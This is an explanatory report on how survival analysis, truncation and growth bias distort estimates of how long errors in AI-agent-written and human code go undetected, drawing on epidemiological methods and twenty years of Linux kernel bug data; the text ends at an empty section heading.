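# Estimating how long errors go undetected when many have not yet been found

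## What is detection latency, and what do the records leave out?

Detection latency is the time between when an error is made and when it is discovered. Suppose that on 10 March an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on instruction, rewrites the part of an online shop that rounds sales tax, and gets the rounding wrong for orders in foreign currencies. The change passes its tests and goes live. On 12 November a customer abroad notices that an invoice is a few cents out and complains. The support desk is slow, and an engineer doesn't enter the fault in the shop's bug tracker until 3 December. The error's origin date is 10 March, its discovery date is 12 November, when someone first noticed it, and its report date is 3 December, when it entered the record an analyst would use. Latency runs from origin to discovery, here 247 days. The 21 days from discovery to report are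 reporting delay. An analyst who pulled the tracker's records on 20 November would have missed the error, even though a customer had already found it.

A work item is one delegated piece of work, such as a code change, a report or a loan decision, that has a date and that someone could follow afterwards. An error is a fault in a finished work item, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and a hidden error is one that nobody has noticed yet. Latency counts from an error's origin, which can come well before its first harm. If the shop had no foreign orders until July, the rounding fault did nothing for four months, but its latency still counts from March. Maintenance engineers have long worked with a similar idea. *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen, 2019) traces it to a 1973 paper on machines, in which a defect stays hidden until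 the machine breaks down or an inspector finds it.

Latency matters because an error does its damage while it is hidden, and the damage can spread. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave coding agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the similar code elsewhere in the project. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average. People who check every piece of work before accepting it will catch many errors within days. Once they delegate more than they can check, the remaining errors are left for users or later maintainers to find, or for someone to notice by chance, and until then people may be building on broken work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its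 output with AI, and found that each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as before. In popular open-source projects, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents had either no recorded review or a review by other agents only, though a maintainer may have looked without leaving a comment. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of projects merging all their agents' pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

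### Two kinds of record

A case can enter a record at its first event or its second, and most of the statistical problems come from this difference. *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases* (Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of each. Doctors usually learn of an infection only when symptoms appear, so people who are still incubating the disease are missing from the data. Hospital patients enter the data at admission, before they recover or die.

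A bug tracker is like the list of people with symptoms in that it has a row only for each error someone has discovered. Hidden errors have no row, not even a blank one. Statisticians call such a list right-truncated, meaning that it includes a case only if the event (here, the discovery of the error or the onset of symptoms) has happened by the date of analysis.

The Vibe Security Radar, the subject of Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, is a list of this kind. Its makers scan public databases of security flaws, trace each flaw back through the code's history, and flag it if an AI tool left its signature on the change that introduced it. They had confirmed 74 cases, about 18 from the second half of 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. The list omits flaws that nobody has published, however old they are. So the increase could come from more AI-written code, more flaws in that code, or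 quicker discovery, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a smaller list with better dates. It covers 22 failures in a personal-assistant agent, each of which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks reported nothing wrong. About 70% were found because a person noticed something odd in the output. Wu measures each duration from when the system begins to fail, which may be later than the origin of the fault. Wu acknowledges that the list omits failures that are still undetected. It also could not include a failure that went undetected for four months, because the system had been running only since early March and the list closes on 2 June.

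The other kind of record starts from the work. An analyst takes every change the agent has made since some date, whether or not anyone has complained about it, and notes whether an error has been found in each. An item without a known error stays in the data with a partial entry, such as "60 days old, nothing found". This entry is right-censored, meaning that if the item contains an error, the analyst knows only that its latency exceeds 60 days.

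In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied about 302,600 commits (saved code changes) by AI assistants. They ran automatic code checkers on the files just before and just after each commit, attributed the new problems to it, and then looked for each problem in the project's latest version. They found that 22.7% of the problems remained. Unlike a bug tracker, their data include these remaining problems even if nobody has reported them. But the study tracked when problems were removed, which is different from when they were discovered, since a maintainer can notice a fault and leave it, or delete it unknowingly while rewriting the file. The 22.7% also combines problems of every age, so it is not the chance that a problem lasts for any particular length of time.

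Let *o* be the date an error originated, *a* the date of analysis and *T* the error's detection latency. The error has had *a* − *o* days to be found.

- A followed record holds the smaller of *T* and *a* − *o*, with a note of which it is.
- A list of found errors holds *T* if *T* ≤ *a* − *o*, and otherwise holds nothing.

Insurers face the second situation with accidents that customers have not yet reported. In Crevecoeur and colleagues' set-up, an insurer cannot have observed a reporting delay longer than the time since the accident.

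### Six invented errors

Suppose the shop opened its bug tracker on 1 May and the analyst pulls the data on 31 December. On 1 May the engineers also started a follow-up file with every earlier change in which nobody had yet found an error, and they have added every new change since. The table gives the true dates, including the origins of C and F, which nobody at the shop could record because nobody there knows they exist.

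| Error | Origin | Discovery | Report | Latency | Row in the bug tracker | Row in the follow-up file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 March | 12 November | 3 December | 247 days | yes | error found at 247 days |
| B | 16 March | 22 April | none | 37 days | no | no |
| C | 18 April | still hidden | none | over 257 days | no | nothing found in 257 days |
| D | 1 to 15 June | 20 August | 21 August | 66 to 80 days | yes | error found at 66 to 80 days |
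| E | 5 October | 14 October | 14 October | 9 days | yes | error found at 9 days |
| F | 1 November | still hidden | none | over 60 days | no | nothing found in 60 days |

The bug tracker has three rows, A, D and E. C and F are missing because of right truncation, and C has already been hidden for longer than any latency in the tracker. The follow-up file includes C and F as right-censored rows, which give a minimum latency for each.

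The follow-up file also holds every change without an error, and the rows for these changes look just like those of C and F. Suppose that one change in ten contains an error and that half of these errors surface within 100 days. Then 5% of changes have a known error at 100 days. The file would show the same 5% if only one change in twenty contained an error and every error surfaced within 100 days. So an analyst who follows work items knows the number and age of the items, but not how many errors they contain.

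B, by contrast, is missing because someone found it on 22 April and fixed it, nine days before the engineers began keeping records. This is left truncation, which Klein and Moeschberger, in their textbook on survival analysis, describe as entry only for those who survive long enough. To get into either record, B had to stay undetected for 46 days, until 1 May, but it was found after 37. A had to stay undetected for 52 days and did so easily. Left truncation therefore removes short latencies, but only among errors older than the record. Right truncation removes long latencies, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

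D is an example of interval censoring. The agent made a series of edits in the first half of June, an engineer merged them into one entry, and the history no longer shows which day's edit caused the error. The error originated between 1 and 15 June, so its latency is between 66 and 80 days. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, point out that nearly all dated records have this problem at both the start and the end of the delay, since a calendar date covers 24 hours. In a teaching example from nfidd's *Biases in delay distributions*, a patient falls ill on 20 June and enters hospital on 22 June, so the delay could be anything from just over one day to just under three. An uncertainty of a day either way hardly matters for A, but it is most of the measurement for an error that someone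 finds within hours.

The date an error was discovered is often less certain than the date it was introduced. Liu and colleagues describe a bug in Intel's librealsense software, where GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The faulty line stayed for over three weeks until a maintainer committed a fix. The project's history records when the bug was introduced and when it was fixed, but not when someone noticed it in between, so that interval is only an upper limit on the latency.

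### The survival function, the hazard and the basic mistake

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, describes latency with two functions. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an error is still undetected t days after its origin. It starts at 1 and falls as errors are found, but levels off above zero if some are never found. Its complement, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability that an error has been found by then.

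The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens among cases where it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a day means that about one in a hundred of the errors still hidden this morning will come to light by tomorrow morning. Either function determines the other:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

With a constant hazard of 1% a day, people find half of the errors within 69 days, and 37% are still hidden at 100 days. A constant hazard is unlikely in practice, because people find conspicuous errors first and the remaining ones are harder to see. The hazard therefore probably falls with age, which would give S(t) a long tail.

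The hazard is a fraction whose denominator consists of hidden errors, so it is a mistake to treat a list of found errors as a followed record. The mistake is easy to make with standard survival software, which takes a column of durations and a column of flags, 1 where the event has happened and 0 where the wait goes on. An analyst with the shop's bug tracker has three durations and can put a 1 beside each of them. The software will run without a warning and treat the three errors as all the errors there were.

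In the table, errors A and C both reached the age of 247 days undetected, and A was found at that age. The proportion found at 247 days is therefore one out of two, but in the tracker it is one out of one because C is missing. The S(t) estimated from the tracker then drops to zero at 247 days, as if no error could stay hidden longer, even though C is still in the code at 257 days. Undiscovered errors are also missing from the counts at younger ages, and the problem is worst for recent work. An error made on 5 October, as E was, can be in the tracker on 31 December only if its latency was 87 days or less. This biases the estimate towards short latencies, and the bias is larger the faster the volume of work is growing.

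Adding censored rows to the tracker by hand would not fix this, because the tracker contains no information about how many to add or how old they should be. Removing censored rows from a follow-up file is easy, and anyone who filters the file down to "items with a known error" before averaging has done it. Charniga and colleagues note that discarding right-censored cases amounts to right-truncating the data. For the shop, the result is a found-error average (the plain mean latency of the errors discovered so far) of 107 to 112 days, depending on when D was made.

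People can make the same mistake without survival software, just by reading simple rates. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, while the rates at which engineers reverted changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat. Reverts and fixes mostly record errors that someone has found, so the rates would stay flat if the new work were as sound as the old, but they could also stay flat for a time if it contained more errors and those errors took longer to surface.

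## How far does the average over found errors understate latency?

When the volume of work is growing fast, the average over found errors can be several times too short. If errors take 24 months on average to be found and the volume of work doubles every six months, the errors found so far will have an average latency of about 6.4 months. A record that is only a year old gives a similarly misleading average even if the volume of work isn't growing.

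### How growth shortens the average

Errors found this month with a latency of one month were made last month, while those with a latency of 13 months were made a year earlier, when there was a quarter as much work and so, at the same error rate, a quarter as many errors to find. Long latencies are therefore less common among the errors found this month than among errors in general.

To put this exactly, suppose that errors originate at a rate proportional to e^(rt) at date t, where r is the growth rate. Let f(u) be the density of latency, so that a fraction f(u)du of errors have a latency between u and u + du. An error found on date s with latency u must have originated on date s − u, so the number of such errors is proportional to

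e^(r(s−u)) f(u) = e^(rs) × f(u)e^(−ru)

The factor e^(rs) is the same for every error found on date s. It affects how many there are, but not their mix of latencies. Dividing by the total gives the density of latency among found errors:

g(u) = f(u)e^(−ru) / ∫₀^∞ f(v)e^(−rv) dv

The date s has dropped out, so a list built up over many dates has the same mix of latencies as one day's discoveries. The integral in the denominator is the share of all errors made so far that people have found. On a date when people make e^(rs) errors, they find e^(rs) times the integral, and the running totals keep the same ratio.

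The simplest case is a constant hazard λ, where latency has an exponential distribution with density f(u) = λe^(−λu) and mean 1/λ. Multiplying by e^(−ru) gives λe^(−(λ+r)u), which has the same form with λ + r in place of λ. So

- the found-error average is 1/(λ + r), and
- the share of errors found so far is λ/(λ + r).

With a true mean of 24 months, λ is 1/24, or about 0.0417 a month. A doubling every six months gives r = ln 2/6, or about 0.1155 a month. The sum is 0.1572, so the average over found errors is 6.4 months and the share found is 26.5%.

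The average over found errors leaves out the longer latencies of the errors not yet found. Of 1,000 errors made so far, people have found 265, with an average latency of 6.4 months. The other 735 have also been hidden for 6.4 months on average, and because the hazard is constant, they will stay hidden for another 24 months on average. Their latencies will therefore average 30.4 months, which brings the average for all 1,000 errors to 24 months.

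The next table keeps the true mean at 24 months and varies the growth.

| Volume doubles every | Found-error average | Share of errors found | Ceiling on the average (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 14.2 months | 59.1% | 34.6 months |
| 12 months | 10.1 months | 41.9% | 17.3 months |
| 6 months | 6.4 months | 26.5% | 8.7 months |
| 3 months | 3.7 months | 15.3% | 4.3 months |

The last column matters most for anyone estimating latency from a bug tracker. The average over found errors, 1/(λ + r), can't exceed 1/r, however small λ is. If work doubles every three months, the average is 3.7 months when the true mean is two years and 4.3 months when the true mean is two centuries. The same limit applies beyond a constant hazard, to any latency whose density falls with age, which includes every case in which the hazard falls.

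### What epidemiologists worked out first

*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) sets out the same mathematics for outbreaks and cites earlier work on the effect. Its main example is the generation time, which is the time from when a person is infected to when they infect someone else. Contact tracers usually start from a new case and look back for its source. In a growing outbreak, recently infected people far outnumber those infected long ago, so the tracers see too many short generation times.

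They work mostly with gamma distributions, a flexible family with shape α, rate λ and mean α/λ. (The exponential is the case α = 1.) Growth at rate r leaves α unchanged and raises λ to λ + r. In their Ebola-like example, α is 3, the true mean is 15 days and r is 0.0387 a day, so the intervals seen by looking back average 12.6 days.

This bias is much milder than in the software example, partly because the intervals are shorter relative to the growth and partly because they vary less. Growth distorts the average only when latencies vary. If every error took exactly 24 months to surface, every found error would have a latency of 24 months, and the average would be correct. When growth is slow, the average falls short by roughly the growth rate r times the variance of latency.

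The hazard for software errors probably falls with age, which makes latencies vary widely. A gamma distribution with α = ½ has a falling hazard. If its mean is 24 months and volume doubles every six months, the errors found so far have an average latency of only 3.7 months, even though they make up 39% of all errors. With α = 3 and the same mean and growth, the average is 12.5 months, but only 14% of errors have been found. So the average over found errors can be far from the true mean even when a high share of errors has been found.

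Britton and Scalia Tomba also show that, in a growing epidemic, dividing the deaths so far by the cases so far understates how deadly a disease is, because many recent patients who will die are still alive. If cases grow exponentially at rate r and the time to death is exponentially distributed with mean μ, the true rate is 1 + rμ times this crude rate. In their Ebola example, cases double every 20 days and death takes nine days on average, so the crude rate is about 24% too low.

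The same factor applies to errors found per change. In the software example 1 + rμ is about 3.8. If one change in ten contained an error, a team counting known errors would see about one in 38. (If some errors are never found, the count is lower still, but the found-error average stays the same.)

### A young record without growth

The average over found errors can understate latency even without growth. epinowcast's *Guide to the statistical models implemented in epidist*, which documents software for estimating epidemic delays, gives a version of the formula that works for any history. It distinguishes the forward distribution of delays, among people who had the first event on a given date, from the backward distribution, among people who had the second event on a given date. In the backward distribution, each latency u is weighted by the number of first events that happened u before that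 date. If the work started only recently, that number is zero for long latencies.

Suppose a team began delegating to an agent 12 months ago and has given it the same amount of work every month since. An error with a latency of one month could have been found by now if it originated in any of the first 11 months, but an error with a latency of 11 months had to originate in the first month. The density of latency u among found errors is therefore proportional to f(u)(12 − u), up to u = 12, where f is the density among all errors. If latency is exponential with a true mean of 24 months, the average latency of found errors is 3.7 months, and the team has found 21% of the errors.

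A different true mean would hardly have changed the average over found errors. It would be 2.9 months if the true mean were 6 months, and 4.0 months if the true mean were 20 years. For any latency whose density falls with age, the average over a 12-month record can't exceed 4 months, a third of the record's length. If a team reports after a year of delegation that its errors surface in about four months, that figure mostly reflects how long it has been delegating.

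If the work continues at the same pace, the average over the whole list rises to 6.8 months after two years and 18.3 months after ten, even if people find errors just as quickly as before. If the pace increases, the average rises more slowly or not at all, because new errors keep outnumbering old ones. In plausible simulated outbreaks that epinowcast cites, ignoring right truncation and the rounding of dates made the estimated means more than 30% too short.

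### Two groups that differ only in growth

The bias cancels in a comparison of two kinds of work only if both grow in the same way. Suppose that errors by people and by agents both take 24 months on average to surface, but the amount of work people do doubles every 24 months and the amount agents do doubles every six. The found-error averages are then 14.2 months for people and 6.4 for agents, so agents' errors seem to surface more than twice as fast. Even if agents' errors took 48 months on average to surface, their found-error average would be only 7.3 months.

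Observed error rates are biased in the same direction. People would have found 59.1% of the errors in the slower-growing work and 26.5% of those in the agents' work, so if the true error rates were identical, the agents' work would appear to contain fewer than half as many errors per change.

This happened in real data from the Netherlands when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus replaced Delta. *Shorter serial intervals in SARS-CoV-2 cases with Omicron BA.1 variant* reports mean incubation periods of 3.2 days for 258 cases presumed to be Omicron and 4.4 days for 255 presumed to be Delta. Symptoms began between 1 December 2021 and 2 January 2022 in all of them, so the researchers were looking back from the second event, symptom onset, to infection. The credible intervals didn't overlap, so chance was an unlikely explanation for the difference.

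But Omicron was spreading quickly in those weeks while Delta was receding. Growth of 0.15 a day for Omicron and a decline of 0.05 a day for Delta roughly fit the Dutch case counts. With those rates, fitting a gamma distribution to each published mean and standard deviation and undoing the shift from λ to λ + r gives 4.1 days for both variants. The whole difference could be an effect of growth, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

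*Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology* simulates this effect for two pathogens whose true mean generation times differed by 0.4 days. When one grew at a rate of 0.2 per day and the other shrank at the same rate, the measured difference was 2.0 days.

### When growth stops

The bias also changes over time within a single group. Suppose the volume of work has doubled every six months for years and then levels off, while errors still take 24 months on average to surface. The average latency of errors found in a given month is 6.4 months in the last month of growth, 9.2 months a year later, 12.7 after two years, and 18.0 after four.

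This happens because the errors from the busiest period are getting old. While volume was growing, newer errors always outnumbered them. Once volume is steady, newer errors no longer do, and the old errors make up a growing share of each month's discoveries.

The number of discoveries rises too. In the last month of growth, people find 26.5% as many errors as that month's work introduces. A year later they find 55% as many, so monthly discoveries have roughly doubled although the volume of work hasn't changed. The reviewers in this example are exactly as good as before, but a manager who saw twice as many errors, each apparently hidden for longer, would have good reason to worry that they had become careless.

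### How fast is AI-written code growing?

How much of this applies to AI-written code depends on r, the growth rate of errors made. Nobody measures r directly, and published figures on volume imply very different rates.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces that agents leave, such as a dedicated account name or a signature in the commit message. In 315,426 projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity (excluding conventional bots) in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. If this rise is read as growth in volume, AI-attributed commits doubled about every six weeks.

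The rise in agents' share of commits shouldn't be read as a measure of overall growth in their use. The sample consists of projects where an agent's commit appeared between December and April. A project that first used an agent in March therefore counts in December with a share of zero, which makes a rise nearly inevitable. Detection is also incomplete. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searching by account name alone found 3.3% of the commits that the combined methods found in the October 2025 data, and even the combined count is a lower bound. If more agents begin to sign their work, the measured share will rise even if they do no more work. The most recent commits are also incompletely collected, so the series ends in March.

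Another calculation from the same census gives much slower growth. The census counted 850,157 Claude Code commits over about eight months of 2025 and 886,122 over the five months from December. The monthly average therefore rose from about 106,000 to 177,000, which means it doubled roughly every ten months. This comparison also has weaknesses, since the later data cover more repositories and include an incomplete April.

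EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) reports newer figures from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the code-hosting company GitHub. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. The share grew only about 2.4-fold because the total grew too. A share also cannot exceed 100%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI already writes about 90% of pull requests, so the share can barely rise further, but the volume can still double.

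A share can also rise because people write less code. AI World, a website that follows critical open-source projects, found that human-authored code declined for two consecutive months from March 2026. The share also depends on which projects are counted and how agents are detected. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of them, less than half of GitHub's September figure. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, and many agents leave no public mark.

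Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that merged pull requests across GitHub, from people and agents together, grew fourfold in a year. This matches the doubling every six months used in the worked example.

The last column of this table gives the average over found errors that each rate of error growth would eventually produce if the true mean latency were 24 months.

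| Measure | Growth | Doubling time | Found-error average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-attributed commits in adopting projects (Khosravani and Mockus) | 4.2-fold in 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.9 months |
| Number of agent-started pull requests (EconoTimes) | 6-fold in 6 months | 2.3 months | 2.9 months |
| Share of agent-started pull requests (EconoTimes) | 2.4-fold in 6 months | 4.9 months | 5.4 months |
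| All merged pull requests (Tom's Hardware) | 4-fold in 12 months | 6 months | 6.4 months |
| Claude Code commits per month (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.7-fold in about 7.5 months | 10 months | 9.1 months |

The number of agent-started pull requests is probably the best guide to r for agents' work in mid-2026, because it is a count rather than a share. But it doesn't count errors, and some of those pull requests were never merged, so they put no errors into a product. Errors per change may be falling as models improve, which would make errors grow more slowly than the number of pull requests. Errors may grow faster if changes are getting larger. In a small sample from Khosravani and Mockus, commits by one agent, OpenHands, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for commits by people in the same projects.

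The formula for the average assumes steady growth, but GitHub's activity picked up around June 2026. Faster growth lowers the average latency of found errors, and a halt raises it. A bug tracker covering agents' work that summer would therefore probably have shown errors being found sooner, even if nobody had become better at finding them.

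## What do twenty years of Linux kernel bugs show?

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its change history contains one of the largest public lists of found errors. A developer who fixes a kernel bug normally adds a "Fixes:" line to the commit message, naming the commit that introduced the bug. The time between the two commits is the bug's lifetime. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, published on a venture capital firm's website, Qu (2026) collected every such line since the kernel moved to the Git version-control system in April 2005. The analysis has 125,183 records. The mean lifetime is 2.1 years and the median is 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted five years or more.

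One of the oldest bugs dates from August 2006, when a developer's fix for a deadlock in the network-filtering code introduced a memory leak. The leak appeared only under memory pressure, after a particular test had run in a loop for about 20 minutes, and nobody fixed it until August 2025.

As with the librealsense bug, the time until a bug is fixed is only an upper limit on how long it went undetected. In another of Qu's cases, a developer noticed a missing check in January 2024 and wrote a partial fix, but the complete fix came a year later.

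### Fixes from one year and fixes from twenty

Qu first looked only at fixes made in 2025. The 9,876 bugs in that sample had a mean lifetime of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0, and 19.4% had lasted at least five years. Qu concluded that the sample was biased because very old bugs had raised its mean, and preferred the mean of 2.1 years from the full history.

The full history is probably the more biased of the two. A fix made in 2025 can point to a commit up to 20 years old, but a fix made in 2015 can point back only ten years, to the start of the Git record. The full history therefore includes years in which the longest lifetimes could not appear. If developers had introduced bugs at a steady rate since 2005 and the hazard had never changed, the 2025 fixes would show the right mix of lifetimes up to 20 years, and the full history would show too many short ones. The 2.8 years could still be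 too low or too high. Growth in the volume of code lowers the average, as in the previous section, while a new tool that finds old bugs raises it for a time.

The gap between the two selections also varies across the kernel. Networking bugs went undetected for an average of 5.2 years among the 2025 fixes and 2.9 years in the full history. For graphics drivers, the average is 1.4 years in both. Truncation has little effect on the average where most bugs are found quickly, because it removes few long lifetimes.

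The longest measured lifetime is capped at 20.7 years, the length of the record. Bugs from before April 2005 all appear to come from the first Git commit, which holds the whole kernel as it stood that day, so their true lifetimes are longer than the measured ones. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, counted 355 fixes that point to that commit.

### A tag that began in 2013

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year they were introduced. The mean lifetime falls from 9.9 years for bugs introduced in 2010 to 0.8 years for those introduced in 2022. Qu warns against reading this as a twelvefold improvement, because a bug from 2022 can't yet have a ten-year lifetime. (Qu calls the data right-censored, but in this report's terms they are right-truncated.) Qu considers the share of bugs found within a year a fairer measure. It rises from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022, which Qu describes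 as real progress.

But the 0% can't measure how fast people found bugs in 2010, because the tag did not exist yet. Corbet traces its current form to October 2013, when kernel 3.12 was in preparation and only two commits used it to identify bugs from earlier releases. In *commit*, a message to other developers that month, Triplett (2013) reported that the 2013 Kernel Summit had decided on the format. Keller (2014) added it to the instructions for contributors in *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*. Qu's program looks for this format, with at least 12 characters of the faulty commit's identifier after the word "Fixes:".

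A bug introduced in 2010 could therefore enter the data only if it was still unfixed about three years later. Every 2010 bug that someone found within a year is missing, just as error B is missing from the shop's bug tracker. This is called left truncation. *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, the table behind Corbet's article, shows no tagged fixes in the four kernels released in 2010, although it lists 629 bugs that were introduced in those kernels and fixed later.

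The mean of 9.9 years for 2010 also comes mostly from these limits. A bug from the middle of that year had to last at least 3.3 years to get a tag, and it could have lasted at most 15.5 years by January 2026, when Qu collected the data. The midpoint of that range is 9.4 years.

The tag also took time to spread. Corbet thinks developers have almost certainly become more disciplined about adding it. Over the whole history, Qu found it in only about 28% of the roughly 448,000 commits that mention "fix", though some of those commits probably don't fix bugs, so the share of real fixes with a tag may be higher. If that share had stayed constant and tagged bugs were like the rest, the missing tags would have shortened the list without changing its mix of lifetimes. But Qu suspects that tagged bugs tend to be more serious. And because the share rose, the list is missing more of the early fixes than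 the late ones, which for a bug introduced in 2014 means more of the quick fixes.

### The same table without faster detection

A calculation shows how much of the apparent improvement these effects could produce. Suppose that developers never got any faster or slower, and that for bugs introduced in any year, the share still unfixed after t years is

S(t) = exp(−√(t/2))

The hazard falls with age. Developers fix half of the bugs within about a year, but the mean lifetime is four years. Suppose also that use of the tag rose steadily from zero in October 2013 to its full level three years later, and that the record ends at the start of 2026. The table compares Qu's figures with those this unchanging pattern would produce.

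| Year introduced | Mean lifetime (Qu) | Mean lifetime (no change) | Found within a year (Qu) | Found within a year (no change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 years | 8.4 years | 0% | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 31% | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 54% | 59% |
| 2022 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | 69% | 69% |

The 2022 share matches because of the choice of S(t), and the 2014 share because of the three-year spread of the tag, so neither match is evidence that the assumptions are right. Other curves would fit about as well, and the four-year mean is not an estimate for the kernel. But the calculation does show that most of the pattern in Qu's table could appear without any improvement.

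In this example, the true share of bugs found within a year is always 51%. Qu's measure is higher because it divides by the bugs found so far rather than by all bugs. It equals F(1)/F(a), where a is the bugs' age in years. Bugs from 2022 are about 3.5 years old, which gives 0.507/0.734, or 69%. Bugs from 2018 are 7.5 years old, so the denominator is larger and the share is 59%. The 69% for 2022 will fall as people find more of that year's bugs that take longer to find.

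Qu's share rose by 15 percentage points between 2018 and 2022, and ten of those points appear here with no change in how quickly bugs are found. The other five might come from real progress, from the tag still spreading after 2016, or from a tail that differs from the one assumed.

### Why vulnerabilities seem to be getting older

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend in a peer-reviewed study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They studied security flaws from 11 open-source projects that were listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Flaws in the Linux kernel had a mean lifetime of 4.7 years and a median of 3.7. The authors also grouped flaws by the year they were fixed. In a sample of 867 kernel flaws with known origins, the mean lifetime rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020.

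This rise can come entirely from the record getting longer. Alexopoulos and colleagues' sample of flaws with known origins excludes those that traced back to the first Git commit, so a fix made in 2011 could reveal a lifetime of at most about six years, and one made in 2020 a lifetime of about 15. If developers introduce flaws at a constant rate and longer lifetimes are less common than shorter ones, the average lifetime among each year's fixes can rise by up to half a year (183 days) per year without flaws taking longer to find. Even when the time taken to find bugs hasn't changed, they can therefore seem to be found faster when grouped by year of introduction and more slowly when grouped by year of fix.

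Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were introducing vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them, while the code grew older. They noted that the vulnerabilities' lifetimes closely tracked the age of the code, but this would also happen if the record were simply getting longer.

Qu lists Syzkaller among the likely reasons for faster detection. Syzkaller is a kernel fuzzer, a tool that feeds the kernel large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to raise the average time to detection at first, as old flaws were found, and then to lower it. They compared memory-related flaws, which fuzzers usually target, with other kernel flaws up to 2020 and saw no difference in the trend. This is weak evidence against Qu's explanation, because most of the bugs that Syzkaller finds never received a CVE entry.

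The kinds of bugs on each list also help explain why Qu's lifetimes are so much shorter. Only 158 of Qu's records carry a CVE number, and developers caught many of the others before the code reached users. According to Corbet, 672 of the 2,784 commits in kernel 6.0 with a "Fixes:" tag repaired bugs introduced during work on that same version. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) examines 53 releases and finds that most fixes before a release come in the first few days of work on it. According to the article, lifetimes should differ after release, when far more people run the code and can report faults.

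More recent work on CVEs gives even longer lifetimes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,464 kernel CVEs issued since February 2024, when the kernel project began assigning CVE numbers itself. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its fix was 5.4 years, and over 89% of fixes took more than a year. The study counts a flaw once for each supported kernel version in which it appeared, so delays in carrying a fix to older versions lengthen these figures.

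Przymus and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to estimate a survival function from right-censored data. It can account for a known flaw that hasn't yet been fixed in a particular version, but not for flaws that no one has found.

They also found that flaws were fixed sooner in newer versions, after a median of 3.0 years in version 6.12 and 7.3 years in version 5.4. At least part of this difference is unavoidable. Version 5.4 came out in November 2019 and consists mostly of code written before then, so a flaw fixed there in 2024 had usually existed for more than four years. Version 6.12 came out in November 2024 and includes much newer code.

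All these lifetimes depend on knowing when the flaw was introduced. Alexopoulos and colleagues had to estimate this for most flaws from the history of the surrounding lines. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely averaged out. Przymus and colleagues checked 23 large commits by hand and found that maintainers often combine many smaller changes into one commit before adding them to the kernel. That commit can be later than the edit that created the flaw, which makes the lifetime look too short.

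### Are kernel bugs found faster now?

A comparison across years needs the same follow-up time for each. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter of another operating system, OpenBSD, compared four versions by counting only the vulnerabilities reported within six years of each version's release. It began with version 2.3, released in May 1998, because that was the first stable version whose vulnerabilities the developers had consistently documented. The median lifetimes were 878, 1,288, 445 and 645 days, with no clear trend, although the third figure is based on only five vulnerabilities. For vulnerabilities already present in version 2.3, Ozment and Schechter gave a median lifetime of 2.6 years over the whole study, which they called a lower bound because people might still find more.

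The same approach would work for the kernel. An analyst could take only the bugs found within three years of their introduction and calculate the share found in the first year. With the unchanging S(t) above, this share would be 72% for every year from 2017 to 2022. Pebblebed's *kernel vuln dataset*, which contains Qu's data, gives both dates for each bug, so anyone can make the comparison. A rising share would be better evidence of faster detection than the 0% and 69% figures, though a change in which fixes get tags could still affect the share.

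Qu's published table contains one encouraging sign. Multiplying the number of bugs by the share found within a year gives about 6,100 quick discoveries for bugs introduced in 2018 and 7,700 for those introduced in 2022, a rise of 25%. Bugs found after more than a year can't change either number. But developers may have introduced more bugs in 2022, or tagged more of their fixes, so the rise doesn't show that a given bug is now more likely to be found within a year. Faster discovery of easy bugs would also be little evidence that hard ones are being found sooner, and nearly a fifth of the bugs fixed in 2025 had been in the kernel for at least five years.

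## Can the true latency be recovered from found errors alone?

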